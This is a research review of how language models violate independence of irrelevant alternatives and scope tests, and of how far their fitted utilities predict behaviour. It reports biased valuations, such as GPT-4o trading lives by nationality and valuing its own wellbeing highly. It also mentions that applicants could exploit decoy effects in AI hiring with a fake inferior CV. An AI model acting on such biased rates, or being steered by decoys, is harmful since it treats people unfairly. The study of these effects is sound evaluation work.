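In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, one candidate had 3 years' experience of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, and another had 6 and 3. A third candidate, the decoy, had 2 and 5, which was less than the first candidate in both areas but more patient care than the second. The prompt described the two qualifications as equally important, and the researchers presented the candidates in all six possible orders.

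The decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six jobs, and it did the same to GPT-4 for five. The exception was mechanical engineer, though a decoy with the same degree as the target did have an effect there. The effect was larger on average in GPT-4, and warning the models about decoys didn't remove it. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit this by submitting a second, inferior CV under another name.

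They also varied the third candidate's qualifications. GPT-4 showed strong signs of a compromise effect, favouring the candidate with the most balanced qualifications. A third candidate who was worse than both others had little influence on either model's choices.

### A third portfolio

More recent models have also failed tests of IIA, though with a different kind of added option. Buchanan and Foster offered their 12 models a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both of the others. Unlike a usual decoy, this portfolio is worse than both original options, so it gives no reason to favour either.

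The index 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds, measures how stable the odds between the original two portfolios were. It is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. It averaged 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.30 for GPT-4o, 0.50 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. Rewording the prompt changed the figures for the open models somewhat, but didn't bring Gemma's above 0.28.

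These shifts needn't contradict the hiring study, which measured changes in probability. If a model chooses A over B 99 per cent of the time, tripling the odds raises A's share by less than one percentage point. Buchanan and Foster likewise note that the instability appears only when the model is close to indifferent.

The index also depends on the error scale, so it isn't directly comparable between models. Dividing the shift implied by each model's average index by that model's coefficient on expected return gives a rough comparison in units of return. The added portfolio moved Gemma's choices about as much as 2 percentage points of expected return would, and Llama's about as much as 4, even though Llama had the best index.

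Sampling error also lowers the index for Claude and GPT-4o, even if IIA holds, because Buchanan and Foster had to estimate these models' probabilities from repeated answers.

Training can change how much a model commits these violations. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk, its index fell to 0.36 for one target attitude and 0.59 for another. Adding penalties for changes in the odds and for other effects of presentation raised the index to 0.95 and 0.80, respectively.

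The main experiment required immediate answers. In a separate check, four of the smaller models reasoned before choosing, and an option's position affected their choices more. That check didn't test IIA, but it gives little reason to assume that reasoning removes such effects.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar problem with a question about values. Asked how important family is, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84 per cent and "not very important" 7 per cent. If the researcher removes "not at all important", which the model hardly ever chose, the probabilities might become 75 and 15 per cent. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1. Part of this change could come from a sensible reading of the scale, because "not very important" is now the lowest answer and may cover more than it did before.

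### The Jev study

Jev is an online service that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested it with 299,463 calls. They registered their hypotheses and fixed their materials and analysis code before the main measurements.

The texts were requests to banks and other services, plus news stories as a control, and each had one correct label. For each text, the team measured the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong label, first with only those two on the list and then with a third added. They measured shifts in these odds only for the 647 texts where both labels had a probability of at least 5 per cent.

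Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, which would look like a shift even if IIA held. The team therefore ran every list twice and subtracted the variation between repeats from the squared shifts. In the requests, the remaining shift in the log-odds was typically between 0.20 and 0.52, depending on the added label, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even adding an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23.

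Adding a label similar to the wrong answer shifted the log-odds towards the correct answer by 0.10 on average. This is a similarity effect, whereas an attraction effect, like a decoy's, would have shifted them towards the wrong answer. Adding a label similar to the correct answer didn't detectably reduce the correct answer's log-odds when the added label was listed last, so the similarity effect appeared only for labels similar to the wrong answer.

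The result also doesn't conflict with the decoy experiments, because a decoy is visibly worse than its target on stated attributes, such as price, while a similar label is just another category. Rajput and colleagues leave true decoys to future work.

They also added a paraphrase of the wrong label, which nearly duplicates an existing option, as the blue bus does. The table compares the result with the predictions of Luce's formula and elimination by aspects, which differ here as they do for the buses.

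| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | – |
| Luce's prediction | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Elimination by aspects | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Observed | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. However, the paraphrase got only a third of its combined probability with the wrong label, so Jev treated these two wordings as partial substitutes.

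The shifts grew steadily with the length of the list. When the team padded the list with unrelated labels, the typical shift rose from 0.26 with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. Labels from the same subject produced a smaller shift of 0.80 with 255 options. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call had almost no effect. This suggests that Jev processes the options within a question together but processes each question separately, although the team didn't examine its internal workings.

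### Separate scoring and joint prompts

Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two smaller systems. Kev-4B scores each option separately, then normalises the scores. For the second system, they listed all the options in a prompt to Qwen3.5-4B-Base and read the probability of each label. The accuracy figures cover only texts where Jev had rated both the correct label and its rival as plausible.

| | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
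|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift in log-odds from one added option | 0.20 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.70 to 1.10 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, mostly unrelated | 63% | 58% | 50% |

Kev-4B's choices came close to Luce's model, including its weakness with near-duplicate options. The paraphrase of the wrong label took a large share of choices from the correct label, and accuracy fell fastest as the list grew. Satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is therefore not always an advantage.

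The Qwen experiment is the closest to an ordinary choice prompt, and it showed the largest shifts. But this version of the model was only 55 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing, and had not been trained to follow instructions. A stronger chat model's choices might shift less.

The team also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. The typical shift fell below 0.02, but choosing the label with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. Separate questions about values would also bring back the problem with ratings from 1 to 7, because a "yes" to one option may not mean the same as a "yes" to another.

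The study is a preprint from a small firm, AltSlate Labs, and covers one version of one service. The language model Claude drafted the paraphrases and checked a sample of the similar labels, with no human reviewer. Classification also differs from a choice between values because a new label can clarify what the other labels mean. If a list includes "stolen card", it is reasonable to read "lost card" more narrowly. A shift in the odds between two jobs or two charities would be harder to justify this way.

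*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) repeated the test on Laya, a small open model that also returns a probability for each option. Each doubling of the list increased the gap between the scores of the correct option and a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07. The 2.07 figure comes from a version that divides its scores by 5 before calculating probabilities, so a user would see the log-odds rise by about 0.41.

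They then used Laya's answers to pairs to predict its answers to lists of 12 or 24 options. They predicted a correct answer whenever Laya had chosen the correct option over each of the others in pairs. The predicted accuracy was within 4.7 percentage points of the actual accuracy, but the probabilities calculated from the pairs missed the actual probability of the correct option by 9 to 23 points on average. Laya is a classifier, and a language model wrote and labelled the test texts. If the result extends to preferences, utilities fitted to pairs may often identify the favourite in a longer list, but they will poorly predict how often the model chooses it.

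### Checking IIA in a study of pairs

A good fit to pairwise choices does not rule out this problem. Mazeika and colleagues' held-out tests, for example, also used pairs, so they did not measure accuracy on lists of three. A researcher can check IIA by adding options to a sample of the pairs. The best pairs are those where the model chooses each option about equally often, because odds are hard to estimate when a choice's probability is near 0 or 1.

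For each pair, the researcher adds a reworded copy of B in one version of the prompt, and in another an option that is worse than B but not clearly worse than A. If B is a gift of $5,000 and A is a holiday, the second addition could be a gift of $4,500. Suppose the model gives these answers:

| Options in the prompt | A | B | Added option | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | – | 1.50 |
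| A, B and a reworded B | 57% | 25% | 18% | 2.28 |
| A, B and an option worse than B | 48% | 50% | 2% | 0.96 |

If IIA held, the odds of A over B would be 1.50 in every row. Adding the reworded copy takes share mainly from B, which nested logit or correlated noise could explain. Adding the inferior option raises B's share from 40 to 50 per cent. This violates regularity, so no random utility model with fixed utilities can explain it.

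With 600 answers in each row, the standard error of a change in the log-odds is about 0.12. The two changes here are 0.42 and −0.45, so neither is likely to be due to chance. A shift of 0.20 would be hard to detect in one pair, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel when averaged over many pairs. Squaring the shifts and subtracting the noise between repeated runs, as in the Jev study, avoids both problems.

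The researcher should use both orders of each pair and all six orders of each set of three, or a habit of choosing the first option could look like a violation. Adding an option also lengthens the prompt and introduces a third answer letter. A version with an unrelated, unattractive third option shows how much these changes alone shift the odds between the original two. The options should be new, since a model may have seen published decoy experiments in training. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) took this precaution in its tests of attraction and compromise effects in models that simulate individual consumers.

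If the odds change, the fitted utilities may still describe choices between two options. But to predict choices from a list of ten hotels, the researcher would need to show the model lists of that length and estimate the utilities from its choices.

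## Testing language model utilities for scope, embedding and effect on behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues used their fitted utilities to estimate that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. They also found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They calculated the exchange rates behind these results from a curve fitted to the utilities rather than asking GPT-4o for them directly, so the rates depend on the curve's shape as well as on GPT-4o's choices.

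### How an exchange rate follows from a curve

Each outcome in this experiment names a group and a number, such as 100 people from one country. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of every outcome from pairwise choices. For each group X, they then fitted

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

where N is the number of people. The intercept b_X is the utility of one person, and the slope a_X determines how fast utility rises with N. An exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two groups' curves reach the same utility.

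Published values for another model, DeepSeek V3.2, illustrate the calculation. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities in much the same way. They obtained −2.57 for saving one Christian, 2.49 for saving 1,000 Christians and −2.87 for saving one Hindu. The slope for Christians is therefore (2.49 + 2.57)/ln 1,000, or 0.73. If Hindus have the same slope, the number of Hindus with the same utility as one Christian satisfies

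−2.87 + 0.73 ln(N) = −2.57

which gives N = 1.5. With equal slopes, the rate is 1.5 at any scale. If the slope for Hindus were 0.65, the rate would be 1.6 to 1 for one Christian but 3.8 to 1 for 1,000 Christians, and no single figure would describe it.

### What the curve assumes before any data arrive

On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same utility, whether from 1 life to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000, and the data determine only the size of that increase. Mazeika and colleagues' lottery experiment suggests that for capable models the values are also roughly expected utilities. If so, the model should, strangely, be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and tossing a coin between saving 1 and saving 10,000. A researcher could put that choice to the model directly.

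A close fit to the logarithmic curve isn't strong evidence that utility follows it. Suppose a respondent always picks the larger number, and the experiment uses 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives. The choices then show only the order of the four utilities, and the fitting program may space them about evenly. They would then lie close to a straight line when plotted against ln(N), so the curve would fit well however much the respondent valued each extra life.

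Mazeika and colleagues dropped any group whose mean squared error around the fitted curve exceeded 0.05, but a group can stay under that cutoff even when its utilities follow a different shape. For Qwen3.6 Plus, Zhou and Ackerman report utilities of −2.49 for saving one cockroach, −2.13 for two and −1.94 for 60. On a logarithmic curve, the rise from 2 to 60 should be about five times the rise from 1 to 2. Here it is about half the rise from 1 to 2, yet the best logarithmic fit has a mean squared error of 0.014.

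Small errors in utility also become large errors in the rate. When two groups have the same slope a, a utility gap of g gives a rate of e^(g/a). An error of 0.1 in the gap changes the rate by 15 per cent if the slope is 0.73, but by a factor of 2.5 if the slope is 0.11, as for the cockroaches. A ten-to-one rate requires a gap of 1.7 at the steeper slope but only 0.25 at the shallower one, so readers can't judge such a rate without the slope and the standard errors. In the DeepSeek example, if each utility for a single person had a standard error of 0.1, the 95 per cent interval for the rate would run from 1.03 to 2.2.

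Even a precise rate may not measure how much a model values people. GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. In Zhou and Ackerman's results, the top outcomes include saving 60 people from Ethiopia or Sudan, and the bottom ones saving one person from Germany or Saudi Arabia. The models may have assumed that patients in poorer countries were less likely to get treatment otherwise. Stating in the prompt that nobody would otherwise be treated would test this.

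### One quantity per prompt, or several

Zhou and Ackerman checked whether saving more members of the same group always had a higher fitted utility. For religions, animals and countries, the average rank correlation between number and utility was 0.9998. The models can therefore put numbers in order when two outcomes appear side by side. This is the easier kind of scope test, which the NOAA panel rejected for people. Rank correlation does not measure how much utility rises with the number saved, because utilities of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 for 1, 10 and 100 lives would give a perfect correlation.

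Separating the quantities can greatly change the result. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They described the ratings with power curves, in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to an exponent. If the exponent is 1, the rating doubles when the amount doubles, and if it is near 0, the rating hardly changes.

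With one amount per prompt, the exponents for nine chat models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also gave ratings with more context. The last column of the table shows what the exponents imply for a 60-fold increase, from £0.20 to £12.

| What the model could see | Exponent | Rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One amount | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| One amount and its own earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 4 to 10 |
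| All the amounts together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 35 to 55 |

The weak response in the first row may partly reflect the scale. A prompt that shows only a £2 win doesn't indicate whether the next win will be £12 or £12 million, so the model has no basis for choosing how much of the scale to save for larger wins. With the whole list in the prompt, it can spread its ratings evenly. Ratings of feelings also differ from judgements of worth. Still, the same models responded very differently to amounts depending on whether they could compare them.

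The models' choices were closer to the last row than to the first. Five of the nine took a gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was lower. The models' own ratings didn't reliably explain these choices better than the sums of money did. Because a forced choice always shows two options together, utilities fitted to such choices probably make models look more sensitive to scope than they would be if shown only one quantity.

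A forced choice can still test sensitivity to scope without showing the model two numbers of lives to compare. The researcher would offer the same alternative, such as a new hospital wing, against saving 10, 100 or 1,000 people in separate prompts, each in a fresh context. The share of responses that choose to save the people should rise with the number of lives.

Zero is a useful quantity to include in a test of scope. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports offering six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with inconveniences such as a wait. When the wait was zero, models often questioned the offer, for example by calling it "suspicious". A model can therefore respond to what an offer seems to imply as well as to the quantity in it.

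### A water-quality vote

Catherine Kling, one of the economists who reviewed the contingent valuation dispute in 2012, has since helped run scope tests on language models. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. Each model advised a household with a stated income on whether to vote for a programme that would cost between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax for five years. Each prompt presented one programme and one tax, and the team collected 16,200 votes.

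Some programmes brought all water up to one standard, and others brought it up to a higher one. Water that meets the higher standard also meets the lower one, so the higher standard should be worth at least as much. It was valued less in only one comparison, and chance could explain that result.

A harder test compared the household's own watershed with the whole region, which contains that watershed and is about 25 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra valued the region at least as highly as the watershed in every comparison the team could score. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less than the watershed in five of eight comparisons, although few of these reversals were clearly more than noise. The team couldn't score two other models on most tests because they voted yes at almost any price.

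The table shows the estimated yearly willingness to pay of a household with an income of $75,000 for one kind of improvement. The human figures come from the original survey by Vossler and colleagues and are only roughly comparable.

| Respondent | Home watershed | Another watershed of the same size | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
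| GPT-4o | $3,156 | $936 | $2,524 |
| People | $316 | $165 | $300 |

The two newest models valued a region 25 times larger than the household's own watershed at only 27 per cent more. They pass the scope test because it requires only that the value doesn't fall. The increase may be small because households care mostly about water near home, and the lower values for another watershed support this explanation. But people valued the region at slightly less than their own watershed, so agreement with human answers wouldn't show that a model responds sensibly to scope.

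### Embedding and adding-up

The water-quality results resemble the embedding effect, since a whole package is worth little more than one part of it. Sonnet 5 values the whole region at only $308 more than the home watershed, which is less than the $462 it would pay for a single other watershed alone. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because an improvement can be worth less to a household that has already paid for another.

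An adding-up test would distinguish between these explanations. In a third set of prompts, the home watershed would be cleaned anyway, at a cost to the household of $1,155 a year, and the vote would be on cleaning the rest of the region. If the model's advice were consistent, the implied value of the rest would be about $308, the difference between $1,463 for the whole region and $1,155 for the home watershed. A value of $1,000 would make the parts add up to $2,155, far more than the whole. The test is easier to run on a model than on people because the same model can answer all three versions without remembering the others.

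The wording needs care because a package usually takes longer to describe than one of its parts. Reusens and colleagues found that a longer description of a hotel's harbour view nearly doubled what Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay for it, and more than quadrupled the figure for GPT-4o and a Llama model. Shortening the description of club access at the hotel roughly halved its value. A model could therefore seem to value a larger package only because its description is longer. Descriptions of equal length would remove this problem, as would a version that adds words without adding anything to the package.

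Exchange rates also need an adding-up test, because each group's curve describes that group alone and doesn't determine the value of saving people from both groups together. If GPT-4o treats one Japanese life as equal to ten American lives, it should be indifferent between saving 20 Americans and saving ten Americans plus one Japanese person, and it should prefer saving the mixed group to saving 15 Americans. If it chose the 15 because 15 is more than 11, the ten-to-one rate wouldn't describe how it trades lives when both groups appear in the same option.

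### Answers with nothing at stake

A language model answering a survey has no money, so researchers can't measure its hypothetical bias by comparing its answers with real payments. It also has no obvious reason to expect its answer to change anything, and it may recognise the question as a test. Alexander and Kling warn that models may have learned from the economics literature which answers pass the tests.

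In their study, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human means, and Terra's about six times. These ratios don't measure hypothetical bias, because the human answers were hypothetical too. Comparing question formats is more informative. When asked for the most the household should pay, Claude Haiku 4.5 typically named between $575 and $1,650 a year. When asked to vote, it said yes all 600 times in the first round, including at $3,000, although the household in that round had a lower income. Similarly, shoppers in the bird study accepted sums that few would have named themselves. Haiku's votes might reflect a habit of agreeing or, because the prompt always listed "No" first, a preference for the second option.

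Most of the NOAA panel's remedies have some equivalent for a model.

| Remedy for people | Equivalent for a model | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vote at a stated cost | The same vote, with one cost per context | Some models say yes at any cost |
| Reminder of the budget | A stated household income | The money belongs to someone else |
| Reminder of substitutes | A list of them in the prompt | Extra text may change the answer by itself |
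| "No answer" option | Permission to be neutral or abstain | The model may use it too often |
| Asking why | A request for reasons | The reasons may not explain the vote |
| Scope test with separate groups | Separate contexts | Passing doesn't show that the response is large enough |

There is some evidence for the second and fourth rows. In Alexander and Kling's study, willingness to pay did not fall as income rose in any of 69 comparisons, so the models used the stated budget. But the newest models' willingness to pay rose at least in proportion to income, whereas people's usually rises much more slowly. *Mind the Gap* reports that letting models abstain when asked for their values made the values they stated agree better with their forced choices in specific situations. When the models could also abstain from the choices, they did so often enough that the agreement disappeared.

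Consequences are harder to reproduce. Carson and Groves's argument applies only if respondents care about the result and believe they might affect it. A researcher could tell a model that one choice in 20 will direct a real donation, and then make the donations. But a model that starts each call afresh has no record of whether earlier promises were kept, so its answer can depend only on how it interprets the promise in the prompt. Varying the stated chance from zero to one half would show whether that promise affects the model's choices.

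### Whether the utilities predict behaviour

A survey scale is more useful if it predicts what the respondent does, as McFadden's forecast for BART did. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 37 per cent of the time. However, a model that picks the most famous painting in both the paired comparisons and the open-ended questions would also score well.

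Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preferred outcome would make a model work harder. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: religions, animals, countries and policies. All 28 fits predicted more than 85 per cent of held-out choices, and the average was 94 per cent.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The team collected 8,400 pairs and excluded ties when calculating each version's win rate.

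The team also ran three comparisons to check that the quality of the work could change and that the judges would notice.

| First version compared with second | First version won | 95% interval | Clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for a strong effort or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% | 10 of 28 |
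| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% | – |

The last column counts combinations of a model and a task. A plea to try hard had an effect of 27 percentage points, so the null result for utility isn't due to judges who can't see differences or models that were already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce more wins, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The interval in the first row allows a much smaller effect of utility, up to 3.6 percentage points.

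### Reading the gap

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. On this reading, the utilities show only which outcome the model judges to be better. The experiment supports this reading but doesn't rule out others.

The low-ranked outcomes were often good. In three of the four domains, the choice was between saving more or fewer lives, so a typical low-ranked outcome was saving one person. A scale without a zero can't show that the model disliked this outcome, and a conscientious writer might work equally hard for one life or a thousand. The policy domain also showed no clear effect, and it is more informative because its lowest-ranked outcomes included a national abortion ban and a wider death penalty, which several models nearly always rejected.

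The models may also have ignored the sponsor's promise because it was implausible or irrelevant to the task. The prompts included instructions to concentrate on the topic and not to mention the competition. This can't be the whole explanation, since harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt made the work worse. But models are trained to avoid helping with harm and to follow instructions such as a plea for effort. Developers have less reason to train a model to write better essays when the prize is more attractive. Its preferences might instead appear in decisions where it has to choose between outcomes.

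There is some evidence that language models' preferences affect their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The null result for writing quality therefore doesn't make the exchange rates harmless, because biased advice could do harm even if a model never works harder for the causes it ranks highly.

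Other decisions follow the elicited preferences less closely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences fitted to one-off questions with preferences fitted to choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the questions than in the games. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* cites a case in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but didn't systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs.

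Testing whether the exchange rates predict behaviour would require a task in which the model can act on them. For example, the model could divide a medical budget between hospitals in Japan and the United States that can each save a patient for the same cost. If it valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it would send nearly all the money to Japan. An even split would show that the rate doesn't predict this decision, although the model might be following a fairness rule that overrides its preference.
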